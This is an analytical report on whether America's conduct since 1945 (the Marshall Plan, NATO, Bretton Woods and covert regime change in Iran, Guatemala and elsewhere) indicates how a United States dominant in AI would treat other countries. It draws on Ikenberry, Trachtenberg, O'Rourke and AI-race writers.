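# What the record of American power since 1945 says about how an AI-dominant United States would treat other countries

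## The question and the terms it depends on

The United States has been the strongest country in the world since the Second World War ended in 1945. It has protected allies in Europe and East Asia, paid for part of Western Europe's recovery from the war, and led the writing of the rules for world trade and finance. It has also overthrown foreign governments, fought long wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and broken rules that it helped to write. American companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many people in those companies and in Washington expect AI to make the leading country far stronger than its rivals.

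Some of them go further and hold that it would be good for the world if the United States developed the most powerful AI first, because of how it has used power before. Critics of this forecast draw a very different one from the same eighty years of history.

### The three steps of the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the boldest version of the claim in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists, would give the countries that have it "complete dominance over those who don't", so the United States has to get it before China does. He argues from history that this would turn out well, crediting American economic and military preeminence with the peace and freedom that Americans and their allies enjoy. He also points to the nuclear bargain, in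 which Washington offered help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for rules against the spread of weapons, and backed those rules with military power.

The argument has three steps, and any one of them could fail while the others hold:

1. AI can give one country a very large lead over every other.
2. The United States would be that country.
3. American conduct since 1945 shows how it would behave with such a lead.

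The usual argument for the first step is that AI can do AI research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that each generation of AI helps to design the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a lead in AI models turns into national power so quickly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding concedes that AI which improves itself could spread faster. His historical cases cannot settle whether it would, because technologies like electricity did not design their own successors.

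Current estimates support the second step by a modest margin. In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and had roughly seven times as much computing capacity. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a case for democratic leadership in AI, estimated the gap in May at several months or more. Anthropic hoped that tighter controls on chip exports could stretch it to between 12 and 24 months. It is less clear how much a lead of months is worth. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would last, and how a small edge in models becomes military domination.

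The term "the United States" is also somewhat ambiguous, because the record since 1945 is the government's, while private companies build the AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how a state with powerful AI could show that it will not abuse it, expects that the two might grow closer. It notes that the government has already awarded military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the government and the companies stayed separate, the history of American foreign policy would be a poor guide to what the companies would do.

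Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, names a closely related claim the "beneficial US hegemony thesis". It holds that it would be good for the United States to be the first country to gain an overwhelming lead, everything else being equal. That condition sets aside the dangers of the race itself, such as careless development or a war with China, so someone can accept the thesis and still oppose racing. Mateusz also notes that advocates rarely say whom the lead would be good for. When pressed, they tend to answer "American, Western, or democratic values", or sometimes people in general. These answers differ, because a policy can serve American values, as Washington understands them, and leave Guatemalans worse off.

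### The terms

Hegemony is leadership of the international system by one state strong enough to set most of its rules. A hegemon does not have to conquer other states, which may follow it willingly, out of fear, or because they have no better option. In 1944, at a conference in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, 44 countries agreed on a monetary system with the dollar at its centre and created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, both of which have their headquarters in Washington. Britain had brought its own plan, but the American plan largely won because the United States had the money.

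The liberal international order is the system of alliances, open trade and shared institutions that the United States led after 1945. Its best-known part is NATO, the alliance that binds the United States and Canada to much of Europe. Since 1949, NATO's members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. "Liberal" here refers to openness and common rules, and not every member was a democracy. Portugal, for example, was a dictatorship when it co-founded NATO. A country could abandon this order and remain a hegemon, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

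Regime change means replacing another country's government or political system. It can be overt, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which removed Saddam Hussein. It can also be covert, as in the 1953 coup in Iran, when American and British intelligence agencies helped bring down Mohammad Mosaddegh, the prime minister who had nationalised the country's oil.

Unipolarity means that one great power has no rival near its strength, as was the case after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The term refers to how power is distributed, whereas hegemony refers to who makes the rules. During the Cold War the United States was a hegemon among its allies, though the world had two great powers. Some advocates of American AI leadership want to bring back the unipolar world of the 1990s. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amodei's earlier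 hope for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage permanently.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in 2014 for an advantage big enough to allow "complete world domination". No state has ever had one, so any example has to be partial. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of some 20 to 30 years destroyed much of the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Mateusz uses the later war in Iraq, along with Vietnam and Afghanistan, to show the limits of military superiority, because the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still could not get the political outcome it wanted. Both are right about the wars they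 cite, but a decisive advantage in the full sense would require beating armies and also deciding how countries are governed, everywhere, for a long time.

It is therefore a contested hypothesis. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into camps. One camp expects the first country with superintelligence to be able to disarm all others easily, while another expects AI to automate much work without overturning the balance of power.

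Smaller leads also matter, and may be more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would neutralize other countries' nuclear weapons, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave those weapons working but let one state overpower its adversaries in other ways, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. Subnuclear dominance would do little to force Russia or China to submit. It would put the most pressure on countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, which are also the countries where the United States intervened most freely after 1945. In this report, an AI-dominant United States is one whose control of the best AI gives it a large and lasting lead in military and economic power, even if that lead falls short of a decisive advantage.

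### American power since 1945

For four years the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. It dropped two, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and used none in war afterwards. People have drawn opposite lessons from those years. Elon Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that the United States "could have taken over everything and it didn't". The writer Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, points out that the only atomic bombs ever dropped in war fell while one country had a monopoly on them.

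The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949 with a secret Soviet test in Kazakhstan. American and British weather aircraft detected the fallout, but according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, some senior American officials still would not believe it. Four decades of rivalry followed. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) observes that the bomb first brought the United States unparalleled influence and then, through the arms race, the greatest danger in its history. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of disaster at between one in three and even. China tested its own bomb in 1964, after Washington had seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme.

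The Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States without a peer. In the mid-2000s it accounted for more than two fifths of the world's military spending. Even so, its supremacy was limited. According to *Pause at least after unipolarity*, a LessWrong post that predicts AI will bring a much firmer supremacy, American military unipolarity around 2000 was never stable enough to last for centuries, and the world of 2026 is far less unipolar.

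The period has no exact end date. China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010 to become the world's second largest, and in December 2017 the American government's National Security Strategy named China and Russia as challengers to American power. Rivalry with China has since become the main reason American officials and companies give for developing AI quickly.

### Two ways to judge the record

People can agree on every fact about this history and still disagree about whether American power was good, because they measure it against different things.

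One way to judge the American record is against an ideal, by asking whether the United States respected other countries' self-government, meaning their right to choose their own rulers and policies. By this standard, the coup in Iran counts against the United States whatever the Soviet Union was doing at the time. In Nonzero's *Winning the AI Race Could Be Bad*, the journalist Robert Wright relies on a legal form of the standard, the United Nations Charter's ban on attacking other states, when he objects to judging countries by their domestic politics. The standard also applies to AI. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that most of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. An American lead would not answer that complaint even if Washington were generous with it, because countries with no say in how they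 were treated would still depend on American goodwill.

The other way is to compare the United States with whoever would have led in its place. Musk, who was not talking about AI, asked his listener to imagine being a German in 1945, with the Soviet army coming from one side and the American, British and French armies from the other, and to choose which to surrender to. He granted that America had done bad things but asked his listener to look at the whole record. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, by a writer who is not American, applies the comparison to AI and considers what it would mean for human flourishing if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) became the dominant player.

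In the case of Guatemala, critics and defenders of American power are both right, but they don't answer each other. In 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of the country's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had taken property from an American fruit company. A critic cites this as a plain violation of self-government. A defender replies that Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary two years later, and that people in the American sphere were on the whole freer than people in the Soviet one.

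Judging the United States against an ideal cannot show which power to prefer, because no great power has met the ideal. Comparing it with an alternative can, but the result depends on the alternative. Stalin's Soviet Union sets a low bar. In debates about AI the alternative is nearly always China, and Ding rejects that choice between two futures as a false one. A world with several strong powers, or with AI under some form of international control, would be a harder test for the United States.

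The right standard depends partly on who is asking. Someone deciding whether to help American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones needs to compare the United States with China. A Central American government deciding how far to depend on American AI has more use for comparing the United States with an ideal, because it will have to live with what the United States does and gains little from knowing that China might have done worse.

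### Three readings of the same history

One reading of the record is that the United States mostly practised restraint, meaning that it held back, by choice or binding commitment, from using power it had, and that it shared the gains of its leadership with others. A second is that it coerced weaker countries whenever they got in the way of its interests, and that its good manners towards strong allies have hidden this. The third is that unrivalled power is dangerous in anyone's hands, including those of the United States, when nobody can check it. Aschenbrenner himself comes close to the third reading when he writes that it will be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use superintelligence against opponents.

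The readings overlap more than their supporters tend to admit, and the answers to several questions would separate them. One is which countries the United States treated well and which badly. If rich democracies fared well and poor countries badly, the first two readings may be describing different countries. Another is how the United States behaved as its lead grew. The third reading predicts worse behaviour after 1991, when the Soviet Union could no longer check American power, and the first does not. It also matters whether American conduct changed in kind after Donald Trump first took office in 2017. If it did, the record of the Marshall Plan and NATO may describe a country that no longer acts that way.

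The fourth question is how the United States uses its existing lead in AI and chips, which is the closest thing to direct evidence. The last is how advanced AI would change the limits that have restrained American power, such as casualties, nuclear-armed rivals and the need for allies. Those limits also affect whether anyone can rely on American promises. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the country making it could not break it or would lose a lot by doing so, and a country with a large enough lead might lose very little by breaking its promises.

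## The case that the United States restrained and shared its power

People who defend the American record usually start with the years from 1944 to 1951, when Europe and Japan lay in ruins and the United States could largely do as it liked. Instead of exploiting its weakened allies or going home as it had after the First World War, it gave Europe and Japan money, kept soldiers there to protect them, and set up organisations in which they had a say. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry gives the fullest explanation of why a country in that position would hold back, and his explanation does not assume that Americans are kinder than other people.

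### Why a winner would limit itself

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) describes the choice facing a state that has just won a great war and received what he calls a "windfall" of power. It can dominate the weaker states and win every dispute while it is able to, it can abandon them, or it can use the moment to build a lasting order that they accept. The weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so a winner that wants a lasting order has to convince them that it will do neither.

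The winner has reason to accept limits on its power because its lead will shrink as the ruined countries rebuild. Suppose, for illustration, that it wins nine disputes in ten today and expects to win only five in ten a generation from now. Under rules that let it win seven in ten throughout, it would win fewer disputes now but more later, when others still follow rules that it wrote. It would also not have to force its way in each dispute. The argument depends on this expected decline, since a country that expected to win nine in ten forever would have much less reason to accept the rules.

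Ikenberry asks why weaker states would join a leading state's institutions when they might get better terms by waiting for it to decline. He answers that waiting leaves them exposed, and that the danger grows with the gap in power. An institution gives them regular meetings, procedures and sometimes a vote, and it makes the leader more predictable. He compares this to a constitution, whose rules "limit the returns to power". A party that loses an election can accept the result because the winner cannot use its victory to stay in office for good.

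A promise of restraint has to be believable, and Ikenberry thinks democracies have an advantage in making one. A secretive ruler can change course suddenly, while American policy passes through Congress, the courts and the press. Foreign governments can follow the debate and take part in it by lobbying. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, calls these openings "voice opportunities".

Ikenberry tests the idea on three peace settlements. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain tried to hold the European powers together with a general security guarantee. The attempt failed mainly because monarchies could not make binding promises, and the Russian tsar's foreign policy was too personal to rely on. In 1919 the leading Western states were democracies and a deal was within reach, but it collapsed, which Ikenberry blames largely on President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and the clumsy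 use of American power. In 1945 the gap in power was enormous, the main Western states were democracies, and the institutions followed. Three cases are few, and the explanation for 1919 is rather convenient, because the theory predicts a deal and the failure gives it little support.

Ikenberry also claims less than some admirers of American leadership. He accepts that Washington tried to bind other states while keeping as much freedom as possible for itself, and that the limits on its policy in Europe were small in practice. In a review of *After Victory*, the historian Alex Roland notes that the theory describes two orders built side by side. Washington used the traditional instruments of power against the communist bloc, while the rules and mutual commitments applied within a Western order that linked it to Tokyo and the European democracies. The claim of restraint is therefore mainly about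 how the United States treated its richer allies.

### Empire by invitation

In *Empire by Invitation?*, the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad (1986) argued that American expansion after 1945 was more striking than Soviet expansion, because American influence reached most of the world while the Soviet Union had little influence beyond its own border areas. Western European governments invited the American expansion, asking first for money and then for protection, whereas no freely elected government in Warsaw or Budapest had sent Moscow a comparable invitation. In January 1948 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, called for a "spiritual union" of the West, and two months later Britain, France and three smaller neighbours signed a defence pact that they hoped would draw the Americans in.

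The United States sometimes acted without waiting for an invitation. Before the Italian election of April 1948 it warned voters that American aid would stop if the Communists won, and the CIA secretly funded the Communists' opponents. The word "invitation" can also suggest more agreement than there was. A government that asks for protection has not necessarily accepted the protector as its leader, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that many Europeans did. *The Rules-Based International Order* (Trachtenberg 2025) cites the French president Charles de Gaulle, who thought that the Americans were in Europe because they had to keep the Soviet Union out, and that Europe owed them nothing in return. Other governments deferred more often, but Trachtenberg thinks they did so because they feared what Washington might do if they did not cooperate.

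A narrower version of Lundestad's argument still holds. The Western Europeans preferred American power to the available alternatives and said so in advance. Their stated preference is strong evidence when comparing the United States with the Soviet Union, but weaker evidence that they were free to choose.

### The Marshall Plan

The best-known example of American generosity is the Marshall Plan, which Secretary of State George Marshall proposed in June 1947. From April 1948 the United States sent about 13 billion dollars to sixteen countries in Western and Southern Europe over nearly four years, most of it as grants. The total was about 5 percent of one year's American output. The Soviet Union turned the offer down and made Poland and Czechoslovakia do the same.

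The largest countries received the largest sums, but the aid mattered most to some of the smaller ones. The British economic historian Alan Milward calculated the shares of national income below for the first full year.

| Country | Total aid (billions of dollars, rounded) | Aid as a share of national income, July 1948 to June 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.2 | 2.4% |
| France | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| Italy | 1.5 | 5.3% |
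| West Germany | 1.4 | 2.9% |
| Netherlands | 1.1 | 10.8% |
| Austria | 0.7 | 14.0% |

Most of the aid came as goods such as food, fuel, cotton and machinery. A French importer of American coal, for example, paid in francs, which went into a "counterpart" fund that the French government could spend only with American approval. Each recipient signed an agreement promising to steady its currency, work towards a balanced budget and lower trade barriers with its neighbours. The recipients had to set up a joint organisation and propose how to divide the aid among themselves. Congress also protected American interests by requiring that American ships carry at least half of the goods.

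Economists and historians have long disagreed about how much the Marshall Plan achieved. Alan Milward argued in 1984 that it did not rescue Europe, because recovery was already under way. He attributed the crisis of 1947 to a shortage of dollars, which European countries faced because they were investing fast and importing more machinery than they could pay for. He thought most of them would have recovered without the aid, though they would have consumed less. In the early 1990s the economists J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen agreed that the aid was too small to explain the boom through investment alone, and that Europe had repaired most of its roads and railways before the money arrived.

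De Long and Eichengreen thought the Marshall Plan mattered because it softened the fight among European workers, employers and taxpayers over who would bear the costs of the war. The aid let governments balance their budgets without cutting living standards as hard, and the American conditions pushed them towards market economies rather than permanent controls. De Long and Eichengreen called the plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, meaning one that lends in exchange for economic reform. Their account seems plausible to me as history, though it rests on a guess about what European politics would have looked like without the money, which nobody can check.

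The terms of American aid are better evidence of restraint than the size of the postwar boom, because a government that wanted only customers would have struck a harder bargain. Washington paid to rebuild countries that would compete with its own exporters. From 1950 it also backed a European payments system that let members free their trade with one another while they kept barriers against American goods.

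### NATO and the alliance with Japan

By signing the North Atlantic Treaty with eleven other countries in April 1949, the United States gave up the freedom to stay out of Europe's wars, which it had prized since its founding. The treaty's promise of mutual defence is weaker than commonly believed, however. Each member need only take "such action as it deems necessary", wording that American negotiators wanted because the Senate would not accept an automatic commitment to go to war. The United States made a firmer commitment in 1951, when it sent four more divisions to Europe, where a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers in the first days.

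The United States kept command of the alliance's forces in Europe, where the supreme commander has always been an American. According to Trachtenberg, it also set up a separate American command there so that it could act without the allies if it had to. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, it planned with Britain and France for a Soviet blockade of the city but was prepared to act without them. In return for its commitment, the United States gained bases and a rearmed West Germany that frightened its neighbours less because it was inside the alliance. In *Liberal Leviathan*, his 2011 sequel, Ikenberry calls this use of alliance membership "security binding", in which states that might threaten one another join a common alliance instead of arming against each other.

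Trachtenberg agrees that NATO made the American promise to Europe firmer than a promise to West Germany alone would have been, partly because so many countries belonged, including ones as small as Luxembourg and Iceland. But he denies that NATO restrained Washington. He thinks that, if anything, it gave the Europeans more freedom, because France could quarrel with the United States without much fear of losing its protection.

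Japan got a worse deal than Europe. The security treaty of 1951 gave the United States the right to keep forces in Japan without clearly obliging it to defend the country, and allowed those forces to help put down large riots if the Japanese government asked. Okinawa stayed under American administration until 1972. The terms improved in 1960, when a revised treaty added a commitment to defend Japan and an understanding that Washington would consult Tokyo before certain uses of the bases, but the revision set off protests so large that the prime minister resigned. Ikenberry argues that Washington gave up less of its freedom of action in East Asia because it wanted less there, while in Europe it had an ambitious programme for uniting the continent and needed European cooperation to carry it out.

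### A test: German rearmament in 1950

Ikenberry's theory depends on cases in which the United States wanted something badly, its allies objected, and it gave way. One of the clearest began in September 1950, three months after the start of the Korean War. Washington told its allies that it would send combat divisions to Europe and appoint an American commander if they agreed to arm West Germany at once. France, which Germany had occupied until 1944, refused and proposed a European army with small German units inside it. The West Germans also objected to the terms. The American threat to keep the divisions at home did not work, and by December Washington had named General Dwight Eisenhower supreme commander and promised the troops, although West Germany still had no soldiers.

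Four years later, the United States again gave way to an ally. Eisenhower, by then president, badly wanted the European Defence Community, a treaty to create the joint army that France itself had first suggested. The French parliament voted it down in August 1954, and the United States grudgingly accepted a different arrangement that brought West Germany into NATO. The first West German volunteers put on uniform in November 1955, more than five years after Washington had asked for them.

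Weaker allies almost certainly changed American policy here, but scholars disagree about why. Ikenberry sees it as an example of allies using their voice. Trachtenberg replies that no NATO rule forced Washington to do anything, and that it gave way because it could not build a counterweight to Soviet power in Europe without the Europeans. The political scientist Randall Schweller also questioned the role of institutions soon after Ikenberry's theory appeared. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), he praised Ikenberry's account of why winners restrain themselves but doubted that binding institutions limit a leading state's power.

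Trachtenberg's argument is stronger on this case. The allies had no vote that could stop the United States from sending or withholding its own troops, but they had territory and soldiers, and they were willing to say no. The United States did restrain itself towards them, but because it needed them.

### Bretton Woods and open trade

The monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods put some limits on the United States but also served its interests. The United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at 35 dollars an ounce, and accepted limits on changing the dollar's value. But it kept enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block any major change, and it rejected the much larger overdrafts that John Maynard Keynes, the economist who led the British side, wanted for countries in deficit. It also gained because the rest of the world held dollars as savings, which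 made it easier for Americans to spend abroad.

The system worked less well than its reputation suggests. Trachtenberg points out that it was barely used for its first fourteen years, because the main European currencies did not become convertible until the end of 1958. Europe's boom was well advanced by then, and the dollars that had made convertibility possible came from American spending on the Cold War rather than from the Fund. The system came under strain almost as soon as it was fully operating. Governments disliked changing their exchange rates, so countries with deficits restricted imports and capital movements instead. In August 1971, when exchanging dollars for gold had become too expensive for the United States, President Richard Nixon ended the practice without consulting the allies and put a 10 percent surcharge on imports.

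Trade is a better example of sharing. In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and then cut tariffs in a series of negotiating rounds. The Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, lowered tariffs on industrial goods by roughly a third. The United States opened the world's largest market to its former enemies and sponsored Japan's entry in 1955, while Britain, France and a dozen other members refused to give Japan full GATT rights. Domestic politics limited this openness. Congress never approved a planned trade organisation with wider powers, and in 1955 the United States obtained a waiver that let it keep restricting farm imports.

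Trachtenberg cites the trade economist Douglas Irwin, who found no sign that GATT sped up liberalisation much in its first decade. World exports and imports together came to about 22 percent of output in 1960 and 24 percent in 1969, then climbed to 61 percent by 2008, long after the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates ended. Higher oil prices explain some of the jump in the 1970s, but it is still hard to credit the post-war institutions with most of the growth in trade. American willingness to buy from other countries, and to let them catch up, probably mattered more.

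### Self-interest and the Soviet threat

Ikenberry accepts the obvious objection that the United States did all this for itself. He argues that an order of agreed rules protected American interests, conserved American power and prolonged American influence. He sees this self-interest as a strength, because a country that benefits from keeping its promises has a reason to keep them even after an election brings in a president who feels no goodwill. The opening chapter of his sequel, *Crisis of the Old Order*, describes a United States that supported the rules and also enjoyed special rights and privileges under them.

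The answer is good, but it makes restraint depend on a calculation that can change. Ikenberry himself wrote in 2005 that American officials would have an incentive to loosen their commitments only if they thought unipolarity would last forever. At the time, he could point to the rise of China and India as evidence that it would not.

A harder objection is that the United States and its allies behaved well only while the Soviet threat lasted, because Washington needed allies and the allies needed protection. Ikenberry (1998) replies in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that the order outlived the threat. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, had expected the alliances to fade. Instead, NATO took in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999, and neither Japan nor Germany armed itself against the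 United States. Ikenberry adds in *After Victory* that Western institutions helped to end the Cold War, because Soviet leaders could let a united Germany join NATO with less fear that the West would take advantage of them.

The survival of the alliances is evidence against the idea that fear explains everything, but it does not prove that institutions explain the rest. Ikenberry mentions that some realists have another explanation: American power after 1991 was so great that opposing it would have been pointless. In that case, allies would have stayed whether or not the rules restrained anyone. He also concedes that without the Cold War, a formal alliance would probably have been less intense. The Soviet threat explains a good part of why the bargain was generous, and inertia and mutual benefit may explain why it held.

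The strong version of the theory held that the United States had tied itself so tightly into alliances and institutions that it could no longer break free. After the invasion of Iraq, Ikenberry retreated to a weaker version, in which a president can try to break free but will not want to, and will face consequences if he does. This version is easier to believe, but it depends entirely on those consequences, which allies can impose if they are able to refuse bases, troops or trade. Ikenberry returned to the theory in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), after Donald Trump's first years in office.

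### The argument for a democratic lead in AI

People who want the United States and its allies to lead in AI often mix claims about political systems (how a government treats its own citizens and who can remove it) with claims about foreign conduct (how it treats other countries). The history of NATO and the Marshall Plan bears only on the claims about foreign conduct.

Aschenbrenner's case against a Chinese lead is mostly about political systems. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and so could never be overthrown. His plan for how the United States should use its lead is about foreign conduct, and it resembles Ikenberry's bargain. Once it was clear that America would win, Washington would offer China and other rivals a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of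 the technology, and they would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous systems. But Ikenberry's weaker states could rely on such a promise partly because the leader expected to need them later, whereas Aschenbrenner would make his offer when the United States needed its rivals least.

Amodei's version comes from the same 2024 essay as his hope for an "eternal 1991". He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI by securing its supply of chips and slowing its adversaries' access to them. The coalition would use the lead for military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported its strategy. This proposal concerns the treatment of other countries, and it attaches conditions to aid, as in 1948. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he also worries that democracies could turn AI on their own people, and he wants firm limits on mass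 surveillance and propaganda at home. Those limits would protect Americans but do little for people abroad.

In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from copying American models, and the American lead widens. In the other, it does neither, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the first outcome, since it recommends that the government promote exports of American AI.

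Its best-supported premises are about political systems. It argues that the countries where the most capable AI is built will shape the rules for using it, and that elected governments should have that responsibility. It points to Chinese security agencies' use of facial recognition and mass data collection in Xinjiang, and argues that AI could let autocrats rule without depending on human enforcers. These are serious reasons to fear a Chinese lead, including for people outside China, because Beijing exports the same tools to other governments. But they are weak evidence of how Washington would treat a country that opposed it.

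Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression, make the United States a more attractive partner, and give it leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, but it offers no history to support these premises about foreign conduct. The years after 1945 partly support the idea that American power attracts partners, since Europeans did seek American protection. But they also feared Moscow, and they could refuse American plans they disliked. Deterrence and leverage do not imply restraint, because a country can use both for good or bad purposes.

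The scenarios also use "democracies" and "America" interchangeably. In the favourable scenario, all the leading laboratories are in the United States. French or Japanese voters would have no more control over these laboratories than they had over the dollar in 1971, and would again depend on Washington's willingness to listen.

Whether Ikenberry's reasoning applies to AI depends on how long the American lead seems likely to last. Anthropic describes a contest without a finish line, and the chips behind the lead depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The lead could therefore shrink, and those countries could say no to the United States, much as France did in 1950. The United States would then have the same reasons to treat them well that it had after the war. But in the favourable scenario the lead also reinforces itself year after year. If American officials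 came to believe it would never end, they would be in the one situation where Ikenberry expects the incentive for restraint to fail.

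## The case that the United States coerced weaker countries

People who describe American power as coercive usually start with countries like Iran, Guatemala and Chile, which had much less power to refuse Washington than France had in 1950.

For a long time nobody could tell whether the famous coups were typical, because Washington kept most of its attempts to replace foreign governments secret. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke made the most complete count in *Covert Regime Change* (2018). She found 70 attempts between 1947 and 1989, 64 covert and six overt.

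### What the count includes

O'Rourke worked from thousands of declassified documents, most from the CIA and the rest of the executive branch. She accepted a covert case only if at least three primary documents showed Washington had tried to replace the government. She counted campaigns rather than single plots, so the eight years of schemes against Fidel Castro in Cuba, including the Bay of Pigs landing and several assassination plans, make one case. She left out secret aid that only kept a friendly government in office, as well as coups often blamed on the CIA in which she found no active American role, such as those in Greece in 1967 and Argentina in 1976. Even so, her list has 45 more covert attempts than the largest earlier academic study.

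Declassified files could still omit operations that worked so well nobody heard of them. O'Rourke thinks this is a small problem, because the CIA's internal reviews contain no case she missed, and former officials who planned such operations told her that her list was complete. The best-known review, which the agency compiled during the Watergate scandal, stops in the 1970s, so this check is weaker for the Reagan years.

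The 64 cases also vary widely. Thirteen belong to one effort, begun in 1949, to arm or encourage resistance inside the Soviet Union and the countries it controlled in Eastern Europe. Few critics of American power would count the Soviet Union as a weaker country. Excluding every case aimed at the Soviet Union and its allies leaves 43 covert attempts, or about one new campaign a year for four decades. Some were secret payments to parties in French, Italian or Japanese elections, while others were coups and assassination plots.

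### Motives, secrecy and results

O'Rourke sorts the attempts by their purpose. Offensive operations aimed to overthrow a rival or one of its allies. Preventive operations aimed to stop a country from becoming a threat later, usually by keeping it out of the Soviet camp. Hegemonic operations aimed to keep a country subordinate within a region the United States dominated, in practice Latin America and the Caribbean.

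| Motive | Covert attempts | Of these, American-backed side took power | Overt attempts | Of these, American-backed side took power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 23 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Preventive | 25 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Hegemonic | 18 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The covert attempts in the table add up to 66 because O'Rourke lists Cuba and Nicaragua twice, as hegemonic targets until they allied with Moscow and as offensive targets afterwards.

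In her explanation, Washington tried to replace a government only when two conditions held. The two countries had to be in a lasting dispute that neither could settle without giving up something essential, and Washington had to have found someone plausible to put in charge. Many left-wing leaders were caught in such disputes. A president who had won office by promising land reform could drop it and lose his supporters, or keep it and risk an American-backed coup.

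Presidents preferred covert operations because local conspirators would take the blame for a failure and the target was less likely to retaliate. Secrecy also let the United States act against its own stated principles. A National Security Council paper of 1953 noted that the United States could easily overthrow the Guatemalan government by force, but that open action would break its commitments to the other American republics and lose their goodwill. O'Rourke concludes that international rules against intervention kept presidents from intervening openly but did little to stop them from intervening covertly. This complicates Ikenberry's picture of a leader bound by rules, because the United States valued its reputation for keeping the rules but was prepared to break them when it expected nobody to notice.

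In more than 70 percent of the covert cases, someone publicly accused Washington of meddling at the time. Four of the six overt attempts (Lebanon, the Dominican Republic, Libya and Panama) came after covert ones had failed.

Covert attempts brought the American-backed side to power 39 percent of the time. Overt attempts did so 66 percent of the time, but there were only six of them. Nine of 13 military coups succeeded, compared with four of 35 attempts to help armed rebels. American-backed parties won about three quarters of the elections in which Washington secretly intervened, though many were already ahead in the polls. Attempts succeeded most often against weak states, democracies and American allies. O'Rourke points out that the governments easiest to topple were also the ones that mattered least to American security.

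Setting up a new government was often easier than keeping it in power. About half of the governments these operations installed later fell to assassination, revolution, war or another coup. New leaders faced the same domestic pressures as their predecessors and were also accused of being American puppets. Before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Downes and O'Rourke drew on this history to warn that the aftermath of removing him would be risky.

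In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of scholarly reviews of O'Rourke's book, Ryan Grauer asks why Washington kept using covert intervention when it usually failed. The first 18 offensive operations all failed, which is hard to reconcile with O'Rourke's view that officials carefully weighed the likely gains and losses. Joshua Rovner suggests that leaders may gamble on long shots when they expect to escape blame. Christopher Preble (2019), in *Covert Wars, To What End?*, thinks American officials were mostly tempted to do something, even where the stakes for the United States were small. If Rovner and Preble are right, the number of interventions depended less on the size of the threat than on how little leaders thought they risked by trying.

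### Iran, 1953

Iran's parliament nationalised the oil industry in March 1951, taking it from a company majority-owned by the British government. Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister a few weeks later. Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and the lost income strained his government's finances and coalition. By 1953 he had lost several important allies and was ruling with emergency powers. That August he won a referendum on dissolving parliament in which voters had to cast yes and no ballots in separate places.

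American officials feared that the turmoil would bring the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, to power. Some historians, among them Ervand Abrahamian, think the officials cared at least as much about who controlled the oil. Documents the State Department released in 2017 show that not all officials shared the fear of a communist takeover. According to Malcolm Byrne's *History Meets Politics* (2017), a summary of a workshop on the release, intelligence analysts tended to think that Mosaddegh's government could manage. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, and Kermit Roosevelt, who ran its Near Eastern operations, became increasingly strident in calling for action.

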